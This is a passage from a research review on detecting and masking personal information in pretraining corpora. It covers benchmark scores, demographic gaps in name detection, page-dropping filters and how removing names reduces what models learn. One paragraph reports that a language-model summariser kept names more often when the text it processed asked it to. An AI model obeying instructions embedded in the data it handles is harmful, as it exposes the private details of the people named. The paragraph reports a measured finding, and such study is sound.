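| SPY, medical questions | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| SPY, legal questions | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

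AI4Privacy published PII-Masking-300k. The 0.86 is lower than OpenAI's comparable figure of 0.93, but OpenAI had used rules to clean up conflicting labels before scoring, which may explain part of the difference. The filter did much worse everywhere else. Averaged over languages, it scored 0.52 on financial text and the same on news.

The SPY results understate how well the filter detects personal data. On the medical questions it had a recall of 0.82 but a precision of 0.32, so about two in three of its marks were counted as wrong. SPY labels only the personal data of the person asking the question, so masking the name of a patient's doctor counts as an error. OpenAI found that further training on a tenth of SPY's training examples raised the token F1 from 0.55 to 0.96. This large a gain from a small amount of training suggests that the filter's errors came mostly from unfamiliarity with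 SPY's labelling convention rather than an inability to recognise names and numbers.

*GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026), a paper from a rival developer, reports an average F1 on SPY of 0.37 for Privacy Filter and 0.47 for the developer's own detector. The researchers used 100 documents from each subject and counted a detection as correct only if both its type and its boundaries were right. Privacy Filter has therefore scored 0.55, 0.46 and 0.37 on SPY, depending on the scoring method.

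Results by type of data are steadier. Uppala reports that the filter's average F1 is 0.78 for emails, 0.76 for phone numbers, 0.59 for account numbers, 0.55 for dates, 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for names. Emails and phone numbers have regular forms, which help a trained model just as they help a regex. On the five English datasets that Uppala breaks down, F1 for names ranges from 0.39 in customer support to 0.80 in finance and averages 0.57. The overall average of 0.40 presumably also covers other benchmarks, including the encyclopaedic text on which the filter did worst.

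### Names outside English

The most alarming result also comes from that encyclopaedic text, in MultiCoNER, a benchmark for general entity recognition. Uppala found an average F1 of 0.21 for languages in the Latin script, 0.04 for the Arabic script and 0.03 for Cyrillic, and concluded that the filter collapses on non-Latin scripts. OpenAI had warned in the April 2026 edition of the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* that accuracy might drop on such scripts and on uncommon names, but its own scores in the later edition show no such collapse.

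| Language | Uppala: names in encyclopaedic text | OpenAI: all types in invented text |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Italian | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Portuguese | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Hindi | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Chinese | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.04 (Farsi) | 0.88 (Arabic), 0.88 (Urdu) |
| Cyrillic script | 0.03 (Ukrainian) | 0.90 (Russian) |

Each of the two lowest scores comes from a single language. Script does not explain the pattern, since Italian and Portuguese use the Latin alphabet and scored nearly as badly, while Hindi scored above the Latin average. Uppala also tested whether the filter performs worse on some scripts because its tokeniser breaks them into many small pieces. The tokeniser produces 1.65 tokens per word for Farsi, not far from 1.40 for English, and 1.94 for Hindi, so the number of pieces does not explain the pattern either.

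Some of the misses are better explained by the filter working as intended. Encyclopaedias mostly cover public figures, and the filter is supposed to leave their names unmarked. Uppala kept only the names of people in the benchmark and treats this as ruling out a label mismatch, but this counts every person as private. The English results fit the explanation that the filter was skipping public figures. Precision was 0.68 and recall only 0.28, so the filter left most names unmarked and was usually right about those it marked. Presidio and GLiNER, which do not distinguish private people from public ones, scored 0.50 and 0.75 on the same text.

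Sparing public figures would not by itself explain why English scored ten times as high as Farsi. The filter also seems to lose accuracy outside English. In OpenAI's test with the explanation placed before the detail, recall was 0.96 for English, 0.79 for Russian, 0.76 for Portuguese and 0.72 for Arabic. These figures pool all types of data, so good results on emails could hide weak results on names. The evidence supports a moderate loss of accuracy in many languages, including some written in the Latin alphabet, but it does not show that the filter misses nearly all private people's names in Ukrainian or Farsi.

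A fair test would use invented private people in those languages. Uppala notes that no large dataset of that kind exists for Arabic or Cyrillic. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) provides a small one in Russian, with 1,810 human-verified synthetic examples. It does not test Privacy Filter, but GLiNER2, a model with 209 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.85 on the names, so a compact detector can find names in Cyrillic.

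The same experiment also shows that exact matching can understate how well a detector protects personal data. Every model scored near zero on Russian addresses at first, because the models marked the city, street and flat separately while the benchmark labelled each address as a single span. Masking the separate pieces would have hidden an address just as well. When Minko and colleagues joined the pieces, the best score rose to 0.69.

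Regexes for names can fail much more severely in languages that give them few patterns to match. In *Langitudinal Bilingual Dataset for Modeling Multi-Party Social Dynamics*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) had to remove personal information from recorded meetings of student teams in Korea. They used Presidio for the English transcripts but found no comparable tool for the Korean ones, where a regex-based method produced a 91% false-positive rate. If that rate is the share of flagged items that were wrong, about nine in ten were ordinary text.

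Korean attaches grammatical particles directly to names, so a space does not show where a name ends, and some common names are also everyday words, including pronouns. Lee and colleagues switched to Qwen3, an open language model with 30 billion parameters, which they ran on their own machines. It made far fewer mistakes, but they still needed 375 manual corrections across 48,697 segments of speech. They were able to check every transcript, which is impossible for a web corpus. FineWeb2 covers a thousand languages, but its developers do not try to mask names, so they avoid this problem.

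### Benchmarks that disagree about what is personal

If Privacy Filter's scores vary with the labels, combining many benchmarks should make the problem worse. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten datasets with 3.35 million labelled items, mapped more than 80 kinds of label to 48 types, and tested eight detectors. Presidio had the highest F1, at 0.1385. Jha attributes the low scores to detectors working only in the domain of their training data.

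Another cause of much of the shortfall is the way the test sample is labelled. A quarter of its items are financial terms from company reports, such as revenue and assets, which are not personal information. The 48 types also overlap: they include both "person" and "name", both "organisation" and "company", and several kinds of address. A detector can therefore find a person's name and still be marked wrong for labelling it "person" instead of "name".

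Other results suggest errors in the matching itself. Presidio scored 0.13 on email addresses, which have a nearly fixed form. It scored zero on credit card numbers and IBANs, although Uppala lists recognisers for both among Presidio's built-in features. The detector Piiranha scored only 0.05, even though it was trained on one of the ten datasets, which supplied nearly a quarter of the records. So Jha's figures are better evidence that datasets use incompatible labels than that existing detectors miss 86% of personal information.

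Hsu and Berlin, of Cisco, measured the effect of labels more directly. They wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 structured types, such as phone numbers and passport numbers, and had GPT-5 Mini use them to relabel two benchmarks, AI4Privacy and Nemotron. For five types in AI4Privacy, between 59% and 86% of the items found in either set of labels were only in the original set. For example, "YV9022888" was originally labelled as a passport number in a reminder to bring "your YV9022888", although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Other items appear only in the new labels, including 29% of the IP addresses in Nemotron, nearly all of which are inside web addresses.

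Hsu and Berlin then trained a 141-million-parameter detector on 1.12 million examples from 77 datasets, all relabelled in the same way. On US-style social security numbers and their foreign equivalents in AI4Privacy, the detector's recall was 0.92 when its output was scored against the new labels and 0.24 when the same output was scored against the old ones.

The new labels are not always correct. Two other language models judged a sample of the disputed AI4Privacy items and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time. The new detector has an advantage in any test that uses its own labelling rules, but it also had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons under the original labels. Privacy Filter did better than the new detector on AI4Privacy's phone numbers under both sets of labels. The new detector does not look for names, which are the hardest type for other detectors.

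### Why precision falls on ordinary text

Most benchmarks consist of short texts written to include personal details. Such details are much rarer in ordinary text, so a detector that works equally well on both will have lower precision on ordinary text. Hsu and Berlin provide figures for calculating precision on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged a given type of personal data in no more than 0.1% of the conversations. By their labels, phone numbers appear in 0.41% of them.

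Suppose a detector finds 95% of the conversations that contain phone numbers. Of 100,000 conversations, 410 contain one, and the detector correctly flags about 390. It also wrongly flags about 100, so its precision is 390/490, or about 80%. If a type of personal data appears in only 10 of the 100,000 conversations, even a detector that finds all 10 has a precision of only about 9% if it also wrongly flags about 100.

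This helps explain the regex audit. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile has one email address for every 30,000 tokens but only one phone number without a country code for every 1.4 million. Harmless ten-digit numbers easily outnumber real phone numbers, so most of the matches from even a careful phone number regex are wrong. Developers cannot use a detector's precision on a benchmark to predict its precision on a web corpus unless they know how common each type of personal data is in that corpus.

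*SantaCoder* (2023) used regexes and a secret-scanning tool to find personal information in Python, Java and JavaScript code. On 400 labelled files containing 34 secret keys, it reports nearly 80% precision and slightly over 50% recall for the keys. The StarCoder project then applied the same approach to 4,000 test files in 31 programming languages. Recall was again about 50%, but precision fell below 4% because the scanner raised many false alarms in languages such as Go and C#, which the earlier test had barely covered.

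StarCoder's developers paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark personal information in 12,000 code files, then trained a detection model on the labeled files. *StarCoder* gives the model's precision and recall.

| Type in code | Regex precision | Regex recall | Model precision | Model recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Email addresses | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| IP addresses | 71% | 88% | 90% | 94% |
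| Keys | 4% | 49% | 62% | 81% |
| Names | – | – | 86% | 97% |
| Passwords | – | – | 71% | 96% |
| Usernames | – | – | 52% | 75% |

These are among the few recall figures for text that a developer used for pretraining, but they are probably somewhat too high. The developers chose 7,100 of the 12,000 files because automatic tools had found likely personal information in them, so the test files contain more of it than ordinary code does. The labels are also incomplete, since the workers caught 89% of names and 74% of usernames in 300 files that the developers checked. The email regex scored so well partly because the developers fixed it after seeing its errors on this same benchmark, which raised its F1 from 82% to 97%.

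The developers also removed less than the table suggests. They left usernames in code because the model made too many mistakes with them, and they ignored any name without a space in it, so they would remove "Ilona Marwick" from a signed comment but leave "Ilona". For the next version, they applied the same detector and rules to a new corpus, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024).

### What better detection costs

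The StarCoder project is also one of the few to report how much computing time it took to run a trained detector over a whole corpus. Scanning 815 gigabytes took 800 hours of A100 graphics processor (GPU) time, equal to 0.25% of the 320,256 GPU-hours used to train the main model. At the same rate, scanning a corpus of FineWeb's size, roughly 60 terabytes, would take about 59,000 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what StarCoder's training took in 2023. These figures support the earlier estimate that the main obstacle is budget.

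Costs differ widely between detectors. Hsu and Berlin timed four of them on 600 chatbot conversations, using one recent Nvidia GPU.

| Detector | Parameters | Peak memory (GiB) | Texts per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hsu and Berlin's detector | 141 million | 0.3 | 60 |
| GLiNER2-PII | 307 million | 5.8 | 31 |
| Nvidia's GLiNER | 445 million | 11.0 | 13 |
| Privacy Filter | 1.4 billion | 6.3 | 6 |

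Privacy Filter was the slowest, although it uses only 50 million parameters per token. The number of active parameters is therefore a poor predictor of speed, at least in the small batches of eight texts that Hsu and Berlin used. At these rates, processing a billion texts of similar length would take one GPU about five years with Privacy Filter and a little over six months with the fastest detector. With a thousand GPUs, Privacy Filter would finish in two days and the fastest detector in five hours. Larger batches might narrow the gap. Minko and colleagues report that their compact detector handles 193 requests per second on an A100 when many requests arrive at once, compared with about 50 when they arrive one at a time.

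Hsu and Berlin suggest running a detector that needs little compute on every text, and sending only the texts it flags to one that needs more. This would work for a page like the Tarnbeck notice, where the first detector would flag the email address and the second, better one could then find the name. But their first detector doesn't detect names, so a page that names a private person and gives no number or address would go into the training set without a second check.

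## Whose names are missed and whose text is discarded

### Changing only the name

A detector's accuracy differs between languages and between names within one language. Researchers measure the differences between names with a name-swap audit. They fill the gap in a sentence such as "the order is under ___" with names from different groups of people and record the miss rate, which is one minus recall. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so any difference in miss rates must come from the names.

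*Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested Presidio and commercial detectors from Amazon and Google, using 32 templates taken from real customer-service chats. Most of the first names came from US mortgage applications and New York City birth records. The researchers assigned a name to a group if more than 75% of the people with that name (or, in the birth records, their mothers) reported the same race or ethnicity. Within each mortgage set, they matched the groups for how common their names are in the United States. The table gives the miss rates.

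| Source of names | Group | Names | Google | Amazon | Presidio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mortgages, rarer names | Asian and Pacific Islander | 441 | 51.2% | 38.2% | 29.2% |
| | White | 1,000 | 18.6% | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| Mortgages, commoner names | Black | 20 | 18.1% | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| | Hispanic | 172 | 12.4% | 28.4% | 24.7% |
| | White | 1,000 | 18.5% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| New York babies | Asian and Pacific Islander | 165 | 43.6% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
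| | Black | 226 | 56.3% | 28.9% | 32.6% |
| | Hispanic | 389 | 34.2% | 20.1% | 21.2% |
| | White | 592 | 29.2% | 26.9% | 25.9% |

Google's detector missed 51.2% of the rarer Asian and Pacific Islander names but only 18.6% of White names that were about as rare, so rarity cannot explain the gap. Amazon's gap on the same names was 13 points. Presidio's was about 3 points and not statistically significant.

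The ranking of groups by how often their names were missed varied with the detector and the dataset. Among the more common names in the mortgage data, Amazon's detector missed Hispanic names most often, while Google's missed them least often. Among the babies' names, Amazon's detector and Presidio both missed Asian and Pacific Islander names less often than White ones. All three detectors did worst on Black babies' names, but only Presidio did worst on Black names in the mortgage data, and that result is based on only 20 names. A developer therefore cannot assume that a gap found in one detector will appear in another.

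Short names and names that are also words caused many of the misses. Nearly all the Asian and Pacific Islander names with the highest miss rates in the mortgage data had two letters, such as "My", "In" and "Do". Overall, the detectors missed 42% of first names with another meaning in English and 24% of the rest. Neither factor fully explains the gap between racial groups. Among names of the same length, the detectors still missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than White ones in nearly every case. They also missed "Egypt", a Black name in this data, more often than "Georgia", a White one.

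Adding a surname reduced overall miss rates, which fell to between 7% and 13% in a test using the full names of members of Congress. If a web page gives someone's full name once and then uses only the first name, removal could therefore delete the full name but leave the later mentions.

### Longer texts and retrained detectors

Customer-service messages give a detector few clues. Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, ran a name-swap audit on hospital discharge notes, which averaged nearly 13,000 characters. They filled 100 notes with randomly paired first names and surnames from 16 sets, making ten copies of each note for each set. This gave 16,000 notes containing 116,160 names. The nine systems they tested found between 63% and 97% of the names. To compare groups, the researchers calculated how far each group's recall was from the overall figure:

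gap = average of |recall for one group − recall for all groups|

For race, NeuroNER, a detector trained on medical records, had the largest gap (0.045) and found 94% of the names overall. Services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google had gaps of 0.022 to 0.025. The open-source library flair had the highest recall and a gap of only 0.006. Philter, which relies on rules, had no measurable gap, but it missed a fifth of the names, and fewer than a quarter of the items it flagged were correct.

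Xiao and colleagues also found that the systems were better on average at recognising rare White names than moderately popular Asian ones. However, they ranked popularity separately for each sex, so their rare women's names include Glenn, Lyle and Heath, which are familiar men's names. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how well the systems recognise truly rare White names.

The names that were hardest to detect again included ordinary words and places, such as "An" and "Cleveland". To see whether this explained the racial gaps, the researchers compared only first names with other meanings, such as Faith and June for White people, Prince and Ivory for Black people, and Long and Young for Asian people. The groups still ranked in mostly the same order. Double meanings help explain why detectors miss particular names, but not why they miss more names from some groups.

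The researchers then tried to narrow the gaps by fine-tuning two of the detectors on other medical records. They filled one version of these records with 160 names drawn from all 16 sets and another with 160 of the most popular US names. They tested the detectors on unseen names from the same 16 sets.

| Detector | Names used in fine-tuning | Recall | Race gap | Popularity gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
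| spaCy | None | 0.623 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| | Diverse | 0.950 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| | Popular | 0.737 | 0.094 | 0.127 |
| NeuroNER | None | 0.953 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| | Diverse | 0.978 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| | Popular | 0.865 | 0.065 | 0.118 |

Training on diverse names more than halved NeuroNER's race gap. It barely changed the race gap of spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, although spaCy found an additional third of all the names. Training on popular names widened both gaps in both detectors and made NeuroNER worse overall. A developer who trains a detector on invented text full of common American names could therefore increase the inequality.

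The type of text also mattered. When Xiao and colleagues put the diverse names into Wikipedia articles instead of medical records, spaCy's race gap on the hospital notes rose to 0.071. This remedy is therefore harder to apply to a web corpus, which contains thousands of kinds of page. A developer would need to put varied names into many kinds of text, and would probably need names from far more communities than US records distinguish.

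### Language models and unusual names

Larger language models have more knowledge, but they too can mistake an unfamiliar name for something else. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. One example is Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that resembles "Albania". Their benchmark, Ambench, puts these names into two-sentence texts that would make sense whether the name referred to a person or a thing. For comparison, they put 200 popular American first names into the same texts.

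The researchers tested 12 language models and reported that recall was 20 to 40% lower for the unusual names. When the five types of name are weighted equally, the drop ranged from about 9 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, which also missed many popular names, to 49 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall varied greatly by type of name. GPT-5's recall was 0.97 for popular names, 0.87 for names resembling places and 0.12 for names resembling minerals.

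People also found these texts hard. In a survey, 204 volunteers recognised about two-thirds of a selection of people's names that models often got wrong, and mistook 40% of the names of places, organisations and other non-human things for people's names. Ambench therefore tests difficult cases, and its miss rates are probably much higher than those for ordinary web text. It also compares rare names with very popular ones, so its results cannot separate the effect of a name being rare from the effect of it resembling another word.

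The effect of a wrong label depends on what the pipeline masks. If a model labels the name Albanir as a country, a scrubber that masks places will still hide it, but one that masks only people will leave it in. If the model doesn't label the name at all, neither scrubber will hide it. Pham and colleagues found that models often omitted names that resemble those of minerals from their answers.

Newer models do much better. In an addendum, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash reach recall of 0.92 to 0.93 on the unusual names and are nearly perfect on the popular ones. Developers have released stronger models since, so the gap may have narrowed further. But a pipeline that uses a small detector to save computing benefits little from this progress. The most traditional detector in the test, flair, had an average recall of 0.83, with each type weighted by its number of names.

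A general-purpose language model used as a detector may also follow instructions in the text it is checking. Pham and colleagues tested this with Clio, an Anthropic system that summarises users' conversations and instructs its model to leave out names. The summaries revealed 3.9% of the unusual names on average. When the conversation contained a request to keep the name intact, the figure rose to 18.2%. For popular names it stayed at 7.6%. Web pages also contain instructions, including style guides and editing requests, so a developer who scrubs pages by prompting a language model could run into the same problem.

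### What templates leave out

Name-swap audits isolate the effect of a name by putting every name into the same sentences equally often. In real text, some people appear mainly in news articles and others in staff directories, sports results or court records, and the kind of text can matter more than the name. In the audit by Mansfield and colleagues, the average miss rate ranged from 6% on the easiest template to 100% on the hardest, a wider gap than between any two groups. Xiao and colleagues found that two of the hardest hospital notes had names scattered through long lists of medication, with few clues around them. A community's true miss rate could be well above the template figure if its names appear more often in lists, or lower if they appear more often in full sentences.

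Swapping names also puts some names in contexts where real writers would seldom use them. Most of the systems that Xiao and colleagues tested found a name more easily when its usual gender matched the surrounding text, such as a woman's name after "Mrs." or a man's name after "son". Random swaps break such matches, so they may make a detector look worse than it would on the original pages.

Both older audits also used American name lists. They chose names strongly associated with one group, so they provide little evidence about people whose names are common in several groups. Mansfield and colleagues found too few names of Indigenous or multiracial people to assess those groups properly. The audits' results date from 2022 and 2023 and may not apply to the current versions of the commercial detectors.

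Tests on complete real documents avoid the problems of artificial sentences. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) reports that, in a sample of real criminal cases, Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of cases and OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%. GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool, did so in 22.8% when it used GPT-5.4. The researchers were comparing these tools with their own, and the figures may include mistakes by the language model that judged whether names remained.

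A high proportion of cases with a missed name is compatible with fairly good recall. If a document mentions 20 names and a detector has a 95% chance of finding each one independently, the probability of at least one miss is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

One missed name may be enough to reveal who a document is about, even if the detector masked the other 19 names. These figures do not compare racial groups, but they suggest that if recall differs between groups, the number of documents that still name someone could differ greatly.

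### Exposure and disappearance

Uneven recall affects privacy and representation in opposite directions. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 1,000 of White names, and the developer replaces every name a detector finds with a placeholder. Suppose also that the detector misses names in each group at the rates Mansfield and colleagues measured for Google's detector on the rarer mortgage names.

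| | Asian and Pacific Islander names | White names |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mentions before scrubbing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed, so still in the text | 512 | 186 |
| Found and replaced | 488 | 814 |
| Share of the names that remain | 73% | 27% |

The first group has 2.75 times as many exposed mentions as the second, so a model trained on the corpus has more chances to learn private details about its members. The second group is better protected, but its members' names largely disappear from the text. White names fall from half of the names in the corpus to about a quarter. Scrubbing is meant to remove the name of someone whose phone number appears beside it, but removing the name of a novelist or a local councillor also leaves the model fewer passages from which to learn what they did.

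A better detector would reduce exposure, but it would also make more names disappear from the data. If it found 98% of both groups' names, each group would have 20 mentions left, so the groups would be equal but nearly all their names would be gone. A developer can limit that loss by keeping the names of public figures, as OpenAI tries to do, but which names remain then depends on whom the detector treats as public.

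Pseudonymisation can reverse the change in representation. If the developer replaces every detected name with an invented White name, the corpus ends up with 1,488 mentions of White names, of which 186 were missed and 1,302 are replacements. The 512 missed Asian and Pacific Islander names are still exposed but make up only 26% of the total. Drawing replacements from the same group as the original name would preserve the balance, but it would require guessing each person's ethnicity.

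### Filters that remove whole pages

Researchers have also studied which communities lose text when filters for offensive words, writing quality or language drop whole documents. None of the audits below tested scrubbing or the removal of pages because they contain personal information, but they show what can happen when a filter keeps or drops a whole page based on one feature.

The best-known case is C4, whose developers discarded every page containing a word on a list of "bad" words, many of them sexual. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the corpus with and without this step and found that it removed about 8% of the documents and 21% of the tokens. The discarded pages were therefore much longer than average, as expected, since a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 discarded documents, only 31% fell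 into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

Dodge and colleagues then used a model trained on tweets to estimate the dialect of each document. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English, though a model trained on tweets may misjudge the dialect of longer web pages. African American English is scarce in C4 mainly for reasons other than the blocklist. Documents in that dialect make up 0.07% of the final corpus, and the removal rate implies that they made up only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. The blocklist also removed pages that mentioned sexual orientation at an especially high rate.

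Filters for quality and language also discard some groups' text more than others', in less obvious ways. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with pages describing their creators, and applied ten filters to another page from each site. It recorded the creators' locations, occupations and interests, but did not try to measure race or gender. One quality filter, modelled on GPT-3's, removed 33% of home inspectors' pages when set to discard the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. Filters of this kind generally favoured news, research and entertainment, and slightly favoured more prestigious occupations.

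One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages did mix languages, but in other cases the filters misclassified English passages because they contained names of people, products or places from outside the English-speaking world. A person's name can therefore get a page removed even if no privacy detector recognises the name. Lucy and colleagues add that removing a page is not always harmful, since some creators would prefer to keep their work out of training data.

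The direction of the effect also depends on the filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) examined how seven filters affected mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It grouped people by gender and by whether they were Western or postcolonial, a category that covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in the West. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

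| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful content make women's underrepresentation worse. But by their counts, filtering with the list of sexual words reduced women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%. The Reddit-based quality filter removed far more text and raised women's share to 24.7%. Their audit covers only people in Wikidata, so it does not show what happens to private individuals like Ilona Marwick.

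A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at words for gender and origin as well as the names of known people. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the same list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The percentages would be lower across all text about either group. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in a sample chosen to include many disagreements.

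The same audit shows that filters for offensive text cannot replace scrubbing. Stranisci and colleagues ran Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on about 257,000 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. About a third of the sentences it labeled unsafe were in its privacy category.

Privacy filters that remove whole pages or sites could also have uneven effects. Dolma discards pages with more than five detected pieces of personal information, so a chess club would lose a page listing six officers' email addresses, while a large company whose website uses a contact form would lose nothing.

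## What models know when names are removed before pretraining

Masking a name separates a person from every fact in the passage, whereas masking an email address removes only a string that few people would ask a model about. If every page about Dante called him PERSON1, a model could still learn that some poet was born in Florence, but not which one. How much masking names reduces a model's knowledge therefore depends on how many passages have to link a name to a fact before the model learns it.

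### How recall depends on the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this for closed-book recall (answering factual questions without supporting text). They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, over the Pile, C4, the English part of ROOTS and two other corpora. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough. In a hand check of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% were partly relevant.

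The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when some 10 documents linked the question to its answer, and over 55% when some 10,000 did. That is roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of documents, n:

accuracy ≈ 25% + 10 points × log₁₀(n / 10), for n from 10 to 10,000

People who answered similar questions with the source text did best on those about rare facts, which suggests that models' poor results on rare facts are probably not due to harder questions. To test whether relevant documents improve a model's answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions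 that had originally had few, so the deletion could remove little knowledge.

Accuracy also depended on the name and the fact appearing together. When they did so in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only the person did not predict accuracy. Masking removes the name from the documents that state the fact. The percentages are out of date, because BLOOM dates from 2022 and larger models in the same study recalled more rare facts. But there is little reason to think that newer models learn facts about people without reading their names.

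### A corpus without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of masking. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with placeholders instead of names. Both models in a pair had the same architecture, amount of text and training settings. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. Most trained on 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news articles, and a 1.7-billion-parameter pair also trained on 10 billion and 20 billion tokens of more varied text.

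The researchers found names with a recogniser from the flair library and replaced each one with a tag giving its type and an identifier, such as PERSON184. A name repeated within a document kept the same tag, but "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually got different ones. Each tag was a single token in the model's vocabulary.

The masking went well beyond people. It covered 11 types of name, including places, organisations, nationalities, products, events, laws, languages and the titles of books and songs. Dates and numbers stayed, because the researchers thought that a model needs them to make sense of a text. The Tarnbeck notice would come out roughly like this:

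> ORGANIZATION1 has a new treasurer, PERSON1. To pay your subscription, write to ilona.marwick@tarnbeckchess.example or ring 614-555-0142. PERSON2, the only blind piano tuner in GPE1, has played for the club since 2011.

GPE stands for "geopolitical entity", meaning a country, state or city. The recogniser has no category for email addresses or phone numbers, so it would probably leave both in place. Removing names but leaving contact details is nearly the reverse of what developers of open corpora do, and it makes the study a test of lost knowledge rather than privacy.

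The researchers read 50 documents and estimated that the recogniser had also missed about 13% of name mentions, which stayed in the training text.

### Recall without supporting text

The models trained on placeholders answered almost no factual questions from memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on LAMA, a set of short factual statements to complete, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, asked here without the articles.

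| Model and training tokens | LAMA, names kept | LAMA, names masked | SQuAD, names kept | SQuAD, names masked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 135 million parameters, 2.5 billion | 12.5 | 0.7 | 11.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 billion parameters, 2.5 billion | 40.3 | 3.8 | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 2.5 billion | 34.7 | 3.9 | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 10 billion | 27.3 | 2.1 | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 20 billion | 33.8 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 1.9 |

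The standard 1.7-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the least text, probably because about nine-tenths of that text was Wikipedia. All the models were too small to do well on the benchmarks without fine-tuning, so the researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions. Each score therefore comes from a model specialised for that benchmark, rather than from one general assistant.

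The researchers also describe masking the names in the questions, which is a bigger problem. "In what city was the poet Dante born?" would become "In what city was the poet PERSON74 born?", which nobody could answer, even if they knew where Dante was born. A correct answer would also be hard to give because the program that turns placeholders in the model's response back into names can only restore names it masked in the input, and "Florence" is not in the question. A score near zero could therefore come from the test procedure even if the model knew the fact.

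One of the study's ablations, which are extra runs that change one part of the method, gave real names to a model trained on placeholders. It does not resolve this objection, because it does not show what the model could recall when it saw a real name. The results table lists a closed-book score of 2.9 for this ablation, averaged over LAMA and SQuAD, but the figure appears to have been carried over from the row for masked questions, which lists the same score. The accompanying text describes only tests in which the model received any text it needed, and none of them used LAMA or SQuAD. The factual score in the ablation's row, 89.6, also comes from a single benchmark, while the other rows average four.

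Another of the study's experiments suggests that at least some closed-book questions contained real names. Cohen and colleagues continued training a finished standard model on text with placeholders, and its closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. It could hardly have answered so many questions if the names had been masked. The model trained entirely on placeholders scored 2.9, which reflects a real lack of knowledge if it faced the same questions, but the paper does not make clear whether it did.

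As a further check, the researchers compared runs in which they masked half, three-quarters or all of the names that the recogniser found. The last column below gives the expected fall in recall if the only cause were fewer documents linking names to facts. This estimate uses the slope from BLOOM and assumes that a fact such as Dante's birthplace needs two unmasked names, each with the same independent chance of staying unmasked.

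| Detected names masked | Closed-book score | Actual fall in points | Fall expected from document counts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.1 | – | – |
| Half | 20.9 | 13 | 5 |
| Three-quarters | 9.0 | 25 | 9 |
| All | 2.9 | 31 | 18 |

Scores fell about two to three times as much as estimated. The extra drop could be because the test questions were masked, or because a small model must be trained on a fact more times than BLOOM to learn it.

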